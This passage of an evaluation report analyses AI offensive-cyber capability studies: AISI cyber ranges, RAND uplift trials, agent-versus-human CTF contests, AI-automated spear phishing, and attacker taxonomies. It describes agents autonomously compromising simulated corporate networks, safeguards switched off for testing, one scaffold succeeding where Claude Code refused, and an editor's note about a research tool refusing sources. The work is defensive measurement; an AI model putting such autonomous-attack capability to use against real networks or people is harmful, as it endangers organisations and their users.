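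Horizons from different sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reports a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025, based on five collections of tasks and a single attempt at each. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, is longer even though AISI required a higher success rate. Peters estimates that horizons double about every five months, which is too slow to explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from differences in the tasks chosen and in how each study estimated human times.

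The choice of human experts also affects the estimate. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* took its human times from contest teams, and its estimate changed with the share of top teams it counted as experts. If the best teams solve a puzzle in 20 minutes and good teams need an hour, an agent that solves it gets credit for a 20-minute task or a one-hour task, depending on which teams count as experts.

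The method also fails when models become too good for the tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's suite took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The data could not show at what task length their success rates would begin to fall, so the upper limits on their horizons were very uncertain. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. METR (2026), the research non-profit whose method these studies follow, likewise observes that many comparisons with humans stop being useful as models get very good.

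### Why an agent may fail

AISI's token limit makes models easier to compare, but it also understates what they can do. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack gets the same score as one that gets stuck there.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a study with 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. When it raised the token limit from two million to ten million, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, progress in the models would take about ten months to produce the same gain.

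Part of the gain may have come from giving the model a second attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, indicates that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task has a 51% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts, even if the second attempt has no extra tokens. To isolate the effect of the budget, evaluators would also have to rerun the tasks that the model had solved.

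Other evidence suggests that token budgets matter. All ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' puzzle data were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, so it probably failed more from a lack of ability than a lack of tokens. Evaluators can learn more from a failed run by checking whether the score was still rising near the token limit.

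A low budget limit can also hide differences between models. AISI found that recent models gained the most from larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. This is better than a single score because potential attackers differ greatly in what they can spend.

More tokens won't help much if the scaffold lacks a necessary tool or its summaries leave out an important discovery, but an attacker can fix such problems. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) identifies at least five ways to improve an agent without outside expertise or a stronger model, and tests how much they help with eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip, or the equivalent. Success rates rose on three sets of hacking puzzles. A failure with one fixed scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail with the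 same model.

### Six successes in ten attempts

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

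Six successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would. The approximation used for the uplift trials is inaccurate with so few attempts, so it is better to calculate an exact 95% interval from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. The lower end, about 26%, is the success rate at which six or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, about 88%, is the rate at which six or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

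The interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 26% of the time. AISI's result is therefore poor evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but AISI would have to pay for ten times as many attempts.

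### The Zero Energy range

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes its protections, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that protects individual machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a way past them. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section. They received no further guidance.

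| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

The intervals in the table use the same exact method as before. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault.

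The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. Under that limit, the run would have ended early and the model might have looked incapable of the attack. The successful agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The agents had an easier start than AISI intended because a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outside machines. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the next version from both starting positions.

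AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public versions. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the agents had no internet access, and AISI thinks they might do better with a stronger scaffold, more money to spend or a person guiding them. AISI did not test human uplift.

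### The cost of a success

Money gives another way to compare agents. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. So

**expected cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

At $100 per attempt and a 60% success rate, a success costs about $167. If the 60% comes from only ten attempts, the interval of 26% to 88% means a success could cost between about $114 and $382.

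GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, so its median cost of $168 per run is also a rough estimate of its cost per success. If its true success rate were 74%, the bottom of its interval, the cost per success would be about $230. A precise estimate would require the mean cost, which a few very long runs can push well above the median.

The average cost per attempt must include failed attempts, which often cost more than successful ones because the agent keeps going until it reaches its limit. Suppose an agent succeeds a quarter of the time, spending $100 when it succeeds and $300 when it fails. The average attempt costs $250, so each success costs $1,000 on average. If the average included only successful attempts, the estimated cost per success would be $400.

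The agent with the highest success rate doesn't always have the lowest cost per success. An agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs an average of $200 per success, while one that costs $150 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $250. The first is the better choice for an attacker who has many possible victims and doesn't mind failing. This calculation leaves out the attacker's own time. It also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder, but on a real network it may alert somebody.

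### The missing defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise agents for setting off alerts. An agent could try one noisy approach after another without anyone blocking its connection or disconnecting the machine it was using. A high success rate there may greatly overstate the agent's chances against an organisation that monitors its network.

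A calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time on an undefended network. If a security team had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping it at each step, the agent would get through all 32 steps undetected about 19% of the time, and its success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, the success rate would be about 43%. These detection rates are invented, and real ones would vary from step to step. We can't determine which success rate is more realistic by testing the agent on a range without defenders.

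Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, which made it harder than an undefended range, but it had no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

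Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and AISI said in May 2026 that it was working on this. The defenders would need to be realistic, since an agent that evades a slow or badly configured detection system may still fail against a good one. Evaluators would also need to record both whether the agent reached its goal and when the defenders noticed it. An agent that steals its target files an hour before anyone reacts has succeeded, even if the defenders later remove it from the network.

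However, many organisations have no capable security team, so the missing defenders make less difference for them. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: this section omits the seven-model comparison (August 2024 to February 2026), the 59% gain and the description of the second range as a 7-step industrial one. Only S8 holds them, and the research tool refused both that study's paper and its blog post as not to be used, so the bar appears to cover the whole study. Restore them if it does not. The researcher did not find AISI's own Zero Energy report; that part rests on press coverage. -->

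## What happens when assisted people and autonomous agents attempt the same tasks?

In June 2026, RAND published a second study of the hacking challenges from its trial, with an AI agent in place of the participants. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only minimally, to get around hung processes.

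Aguirre and colleagues found that nearly everyone in the original trial failed the harder attack chains in the eight hours allowed, with or without AI. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges.

That goes a little further than their evidence, because no novices took part in the retest. Several of the researchers had also worked on the trial, so they probably knew what a solution looked like and could tell a hung process from a slow one. A novice might fail to install the agent, describe the task badly or stop it too soon. If no novice can complete a chain without AI, and the agent always succeeds once it is set up properly, the uplift equals the share of novices who manage the setup. RAND's retest didn't measure that share, which could well be high, since plain prompts were enough and, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, a chatbot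 can help with the installation.

### What changed between the two RAND studies

| | Original trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 or earlier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chat | Agent |
| Tools | Participants ran them | The agent wrote and ran its own scripts |
| Who did the work | Novices and technical participants | The agent, with researchers watching |

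The retest shows that an AI system sold to the public in spring 2026 could do these tasks with almost no human expertise. It can't show how much of the improvement came from autonomy, because the other differences could also have contributed. The newer models might have helped novices just as much through a chat window, or the older models might have solved the challenges in 2025 if somebody had run them as agents. It's also possible that neither newer models nor autonomy would have achieved much without the other.

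The two studies also measured different outcomes. The trial measured the share of people who succeeded, while the retest measured whether a system could solve each challenge, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't give the effect of any particular factor.

### People and agents with the same models

A February 2026 study by IBM Research and the American university William & Mary removes one of these confounds by giving people and agents the same models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest on campus. Its organisers wrote 17 new challenges, so solutions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant that offered three Claude models.

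The researchers gave the same challenges to four agents, each running each of the three models, which makes 12 configurations. An agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a spending limit of between $1 and $20 per attempt. This table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
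| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best configuration scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees according to the paper's introduction, or $95.32 according to the results section, which is about $8 per challenge solved. Two other configurations would have come third and fifth.

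Removing the person was not enough to produce a good result. With Sonnet 4.5, replacing the best agent software with the worst reduced the number of solved challenges from 12 to 3. Keeping the best software but replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Haiku 3.5 also reduced the number from 12 to 3. Tang and colleagues attribute the weaker agents' results partly to their restricted tools. The two better agents could type commands directly into a terminal and install whatever they needed.

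The best agent's result is also somewhat flattering. The agent was the best of 12 configurations, its own developers ran it, and the researchers chose it because it had done well in an earlier contest for AI agents. Tang and colleagues report that it reached its score after running for about four hours, but its average times per challenge add up to almost 15 hours across all 17 challenges. The four-hour figure therefore probably leaves out much of the time it spent on challenges it failed.

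### Why the people fell behind

Tang and colleagues argue that the contestants often limited performance more than the models did. They analysed 2,299 chat messages from 38 participants and found that many people gave the assistant poor instructions or left out information it needed.

Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but they more often pasted in a whole challenge and told the assistant to solve it. Some of the weakest teams then repeated the same request in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. Stronger players told the assistant what they had noticed. One high-scoring team mentioned that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which the assistant could not have known from the challenge description.

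Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear, compared with 27% for those with little experience. The less experienced group also accounted for 91% of the cases in which safeguards blocked a request. But the study measured AI experience by asking participants how many security challenges they had solved with AI. Those who had solved more than ten had also practised hacking, so hacking skill may explain part of the gap.

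Participants did little checking of the assistant's work. After it suggested a command or code, the typical participant came back with the output 23 seconds later, and people rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions after reviewing them. The challenge author, who read a sample of the conversations, thought these participants were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent does that job automatically and much faster, so a person who approves everything only slows the work down.

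Some beginners did much better. One participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects kept asking the assistant to explain things and used the answers to give it better tasks. This person solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among the complete beginners.

The study doesn't fully separate the effects of poor prompting from the limits of chat. The agents could run a command, read the error and try again at once, while the contestants had to copy output back and forth. The agents also had several fresh attempts. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to compete without AI, we can't tell from the study how much uplift the assistant gave.

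### What people could still add

Tang and colleagues report that people outperformed agents at reverse engineering by 10.47 percentage points, but they seem to have added the gaps on three challenges, which average about 3.5 points. The two best agent configurations each solved two of the three, while no challenge was solved by more than 35% of human teams. The clearest human lead was on a cryptography puzzle that 63% of human teams solved, compared with four of the 12 agent configurations. Those four included the three highest-scoring configurations, so the human lead was over the weaker agents.

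Better evidence for the value of people comes from "pair hacking", the paper's term for an agent doing most of the work while a person occasionally redirects it. The developers of the best agent used this method to solve two of the five challenges it had failed, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place.

In one of those two challenges, the agent tried to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment didn't have, and used its whole budget trying to fix the display. A person with experience of reverse engineering told it to study the program's code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the code. The agent completed the rest of the challenge itself. This is a convincing account of how a little help can rescue a stuck agent, but the study didn't give the agent another round of unassisted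 attempts for comparison, and it might have solved one of the challenges by luck in that round.

People also seem to have helped decide where to look. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, which ran on the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 they give for a professional. A version that cost $18 an hour came seventh.

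The cheaper version of the agent missed four weaknesses that human testers had found. When the researchers gave it hints, it found each of them at least once, so they concluded that it had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one. Graphical interfaces also caused it problems. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a machine they could control through a web page, while the agent reported minor faults on the same page and moved on. However, both versions broke into an old server that no professional managed to attack. Modern browsers refused to open the server's page, but the agents didn't need a browser. The overall ranking is less informative than these differences, because there were so few participants and IT staff let through actions they would normally have blocked.

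Irregular and another security company, Wiz, found a similar weakness in ten scenarios, according to CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets*. Agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and priorities themselves, which an attacker could do for them.

Newer models have since reduced at least one human advantage. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two reverse-engineering challenges from an earlier study of 48 people and scored each written solution on seven points of understanding. On both challenges, the results for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 ruled out, at the usual significance level, an average score more than one point below the top human group's. The other six models were less consistent.

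One point out of seven is a fairly generous margin, and both programs were small. The strongest agents read large amounts of code and rarely returned to it, which would be harder with a program too large to fit in the model's working memory. The comparison also has a confound like RAND's. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) records that the earlier study of people working with AI used GPT-4o by default, so we can't tell how those people would have done with the models that Doria and colleagues tested.

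### Phishing with and without a human check

An older phishing experiment comes closer to isolating the person's contribution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many in each group clicked a link in an email.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
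| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

The last two groups received emails from the same AI tool, so the main difference between them was the human check. The checkers changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a word or two, and corrected the background research in 8%. The groups' click rates differed by two percentage points, which is less than one person in groups of about 25. Heiding and colleagues suggest that human checks were becoming redundant, since AI had needed such help to match experts in studies a year earlier.

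The result is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence that checking made no difference, because the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −26 to 30 points. The comparison with human experts is also uneven, because the experts sent one general email to their whole group while the AI wrote a personalized email for each recipient.

The effect on speed was much clearer. Researching and writing a personal email by hand took about 34 minutes. Correcting the research and text of an AI-written one took about two minutes and 41 seconds, so one person could correct about 22 in an hour. Full automation removed that limit and cost about four cents per email. If checking adds little, insisting on it mainly reduces the number of emails sent.

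Later studies don't settle whether this still holds. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people whether they would click, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked them to rate how realistic and suspicious emails seemed. These survey answers may not match how people act when such emails reach their inboxes.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out why RAND's agent succeeded where its human participants failed, researchers would have to vary the person's skill, the interface and the model separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing every trial by its AI system, outcome, population and comparison. In such a trial, the outcome could be completing one of RAND's harder attack chains within eight hours.

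The researchers would recruit novices and technical participants, then randomly assign the people in each group to one of five conditions: no AI, chat with an older model, chat with a newer model, an agent running the older model, or an agent running the newer one. Everyone would get the same challenges, all the AI conditions would have the same spending limit, and both models would run in the same agent software.

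The success rates in this table are invented, but they show what the experiment could reveal:

| Participants | No AI | Chat, older model | Chat, newer model | Agent, older model | Agent, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 4% | 14% | 20% | 80% |
| Technical | 10% | 15% | 35% | 40% | 85% |

Comparing chat with an agent using the same model gives the effect of the interface, which for novices is 16 points with the older model and 66 with the newer one. Comparing the two models in the same interface gives the effect of the model, which is 10 points in chat and 60 with an agent. Subtracting the "no AI" rate from any of the other rates gives the uplift.

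RAND's two studies resemble the second and last columns, which differ by 76 points for novices. Someone who saw only those columns might credit the whole difference to autonomy. In this example, however, the newer model alone accounts for 10 points and the agent alone for 16. The other 50 appear only when the two are combined, which statisticians call an interaction:

**interaction = (80 − 14) − (20 − 4) = 50 points**

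The gap between the rows shows how much skill matters. It is 8 points without AI, 21 in chat with the newer model and 5 with the newer agent. Real results like these would suggest that people need some knowledge to get the most from a chatbot, while an agent can largely replace that knowledge.

The researchers should also add the model-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, running each agent with one standard prompt and no participant. If the newer agent solved the chain in 90% of those runs, the participants in both groups in the table would be lowering its success rate. If it solved the chain in only 60%, the participants would be helping, perhaps through the occasional corrections that worked in pair hacking.

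Refusals could distort the comparison between interfaces. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code refused their task but ARTEMIS did not, although ARTEMIS used the same model alongside others. Researchers would have to either switch off the safeguards in every condition or record refusals and report their effect separately.

With 39 people in each of the ten groups, close to the size of RAND's groups if its tiers were equal, the experiment would need 390 participants. The 95% interval around the 50-point interaction would run from about 28 to 72 points, which is precise enough to be useful. Detecting a 10-point interaction could take nearly 400 people per group. Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person try several interfaces. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) did this with bargaining games in which participants used three kinds of AI assistance in random order.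 In a hacking trial, though, what people learned in one condition could carry over to the next.

Novices using agents are probably the least studied group. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a newcomer to capture-the-flag contests who used an agent, and found that the agent provided structure and an overview of the task. But its only participant was already a skilled IT professional.

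A smaller first trial could randomly give novices either a chatbot or an agent running the same current model. Researchers could leave out the older model and the technical participants, because agent tests such as AISI's already track progress between models. If the gap were close to the 66 points in the example, a few dozen people would be enough to detect it.

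## How do an attacker's skill and resources change what a result means?

The same model might help a beginner a great deal and an intelligence agency very little, or the other way around. A report of an uplift figure or success rate should therefore describe the attacker it applies to, including the attacker's budget.

### Six attributes and five levels

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang describes a threat actor by six attributes and divides each into tiers. A profile consists of one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. The last two columns of this table apply his tiers to a lone novice and a state team.

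| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Lone novice | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts existing tools; runs own model; builds systems around models; alters a model's weights; makes breakthroughs | Prompts existing tools | Alters weights |
| Knowledge of hacking | None; knows the concepts; can plan an attack; works and troubleshoots alone; mastery | None | Mastery |
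| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster; 4–12 people; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 with central command; 100 or more with institutional memory | One person | 100 people |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources that someone else controls; own purpose-built systems; large-scale facilities | Laptop and free software | Large-scale facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more | Under $1,000 | Up to $10 million |
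| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer | Several days | A year |

Separating skill with AI from knowledge of hacking is useful because people can have one without the other. A veteran hacker may only have asked a chatbot questions, while an engineer who can retrain a model may never have broken into a network. Retraining changes how a model behaves by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

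The tiers for money and time rest on weaker evidence. Zhang based the money tiers largely on what terrorists spent on 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, which may be a poor guide to cybercrime. He based the time tiers partly on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices them (a median of 14 days in 2025), which leaves out any preparation before the break-in.

RAND instead uses a single scale of five operational capacity (OC) levels, which it defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions, which give an upper limit on the budget for one operation.

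| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state support |
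| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades |

The state team in the first table roughly matches OC4. The lone novice belongs at the bottom of OC1, since even the typical OC1 attacker has some professional expertise.

RAND's scale is easier to use, but it assumes that an attacker's skill, resources and knowledge all increase together. One of Zhang's examples, a criminal group of five, doesn't fit because it has an OC3 attacker's budget of between $50,000 and $1 million but plans to spend at most a week on an attack and knows little about its target. OC3 also includes disgruntled employees, who may have no money or hacking skill but already have access. RAND groups them with professional gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. That makes sense for planning defences, but an evaluator would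 need very different tests for the two.

Describing actors by six attributes better handles attackers who are stronger in some areas than others, but it requires more judgement calls. For instance, Zhang writes that his hypothetical criminal group rents its infrastructure, yet gives it the tier for infrastructure that an actor owns. Still, either scheme is clearer than a phrase such as "low-skilled actor", which some developers' policies leave unexplained. Both schemes describe hypothetical attackers. Working out a real attacker's skill from an attack is harder, especially if an AI did part of the work.

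### Doubling a very small chance

Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each one. He completes all four 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If a model doubles his chance at one step, it doubles his overall chance to 0.32%. His relative uplift is 100%, but he still fails about 997 times in 1,000.

An expert team with an 80% chance at each step succeeds about 41% of the time. If the model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the team succeeds about 46% of the time. The relative uplift is only 12.5%, but the absolute uplift is 5.12 percentage points, 32 times the novice's 0.16.

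Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Over 100 operations, a gain of 5.12 points would produce about five more successes, while novices would have to make 3,200 attempts to add as many. An extra break-in at a government ministry would also probably do more harm than one at a neglected website. But a model could also encourage a great many novices to try, and their small gains might then add up to more harm than the experts' larger ones.

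Relative uplift is often largest for novices, partly because their initial chance of success is so low. A team that succeeds 41% of the time can improve by a factor of 2.4 at most, while the novice's chance could in principle rise 625-fold. Novices also have more to learn, and Zhang points out that they may need help with tasks that experts find routine, while an actor with deep expertise needs only marginal help.

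A small absolute gain for novices can still be a warning. If the model doubled the novice's chance at every step, he would still succeed only 2.56% of the time. A second doubling at every step would raise that to 41%, the expert team's starting rate.

Ratios can also mislead in real trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, but after statistical adjustment their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The larger figure appears to be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The improvement was large by either measure, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

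### Do novices gain more than experts?

RAND's trial estimated a larger uplift for novices than for technical participants, but the difference was very uncertain. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study of reverse engineering, gives stronger evidence. In it, 24 novices and 24 experts analysed two programs, each person with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The order of the programs was also random, so practice should not have favoured the AI condition as it could have in Meta's before-and-after study. The AI worked inside the analysis software, where it could summarise code, suggest clearer names for parts of it and look for vulnerabilities.

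With AI, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98% and matched that of the experts, who gained little. Doria and colleagues explain that the study calculated this rate by dividing a person's score for understanding the program by the time they took, so a novice could double it by reaching the same understanding in half the time. Novices with AI therefore worked about as efficiently as experts, but they may not have understood as much.

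Some experts did worse with AI because it made things up, particularly when they used it to find vulnerabilities. Wan and colleagues report that most of the experts' survey answers in Meta's study also described the model's effect as negligible or negative.

The novices Basque and colleagues recruited were far from complete beginners, because the researchers looked for people who had already used AI for reverse engineering, including students who had taken malware analysis courses. They also relied on participants' own descriptions of their expertise. The result for experts is probably out of date, because Doria and colleagues later gave the same two programs to newer models, and the best models did about as well as the top human group. An expert could therefore now hand the whole job to a model and spend the time on something else.

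Research on programming doesn't settle the question either. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work in which experience sometimes increased the benefit of AI, sometimes made no significant difference, and sometimes was associated with worse results. It also describes how less experienced people can keep rewording a prompt without getting closer to an answer, while experts are better at dividing up a task and checking the output. Those skills should give experts less of an advantage as models make fewer mistakes.

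### The NeuroGrid contest

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports a much larger comparison from NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest in November 2025. It covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

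| Teams compared | AI-assisted teams' solve-rate advantage | AI-assisted teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Hack The Box puts the speed advantage of elite teams at three to four times, but the speed figures cover only teams that solved a given challenge. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

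Hack The Box calculated the overall advantage of 3.2 by averaging the ratios for each challenge, so it does not mean that AI-assisted teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve an easy challenge 60% of the time and human teams 50%, while on a hard one the rates are 5% and 1%. The ratios, 1.2 and 5, average 3.1, but the AI-assisted teams solve only about 1.3 times as many challenges per team. Among teams that solved at least one NeuroGrid challenge, the solve rates were 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

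The contest also gave a real example of relative and absolute advantages moving in opposite directions. On the very easy challenges, AI-assisted teams had a solve rate of 42.6%, compared with 19.1% for human teams. On the easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.4, while the gap fell from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2.

Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI. Teams that brought agents may already have been more skilled or more determined. At the company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Strong teams may adopt agents sooner, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents put those teams at the top.

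The shrinking advantage among higher-ranked teams is also weaker evidence about skill than it looks. Hack The Box ranked teams by their contest results, which already included any help from AI. If it took the top 5% of one combined ranking, it compared teams that had done about equally well, so a small gap was almost inevitable. If it took the top 5% of each group, the comparison included only six AI-assisted teams. Neither method shows how much AI would have helped an elite human team that didn't use it.

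The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusions, because it sells cybersecurity training and its briefing advises employers to train staff in both security and directing AI agents. The contest results may well be accurate, but this advice goes beyond them.

### Opposite lessons about beginners

Journalists drew opposite conclusions about how AI affected weaker teams in the NeuroGrid contest. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's first report on the contest emphasised that AI-assisted teams' advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams.

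Both findings can be true, because one is about speed and the other is about the number of challenges solved. AI could have lowered the average speed by helping slow teams finish, as may have happened in RAND's trial.

The accounts also conflict on speed across all teams. Hack The Box's briefing reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower on average. The briefing used median times, so Help Net Security may have used a mean, which a few very slow solves could have raised.

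These figures don't show whether AI helps or hinders a particular beginner. A low-ranked team with AI did badly despite having it, and could include experienced people who had a poor weekend. To measure the effect on beginners, Hack The Box would have had to identify them before the contest and randomly give some of them agents.

### One attempt or twenty

Suppose an agent completes an attack 10% of the time and costs $50 per attempt. An attacker with $1,000, the limit for RAND's lowest level, can afford 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a success rate of *p* is

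**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Evaluators call the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts "pass@*k*". Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better represents the money and time an actor has. For this agent, pass@5 would be 41% and pass@100 would be more than 99.9%.

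But repeated attempts on the same network are unlikely to be independent, because an agent may fail each time for the same reason. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success per attempt against half of all networks and no chance against the other half, where it always overlooks the way in. Its average success rate is still 10%, but 20 attempts on a randomly chosen network give it only about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

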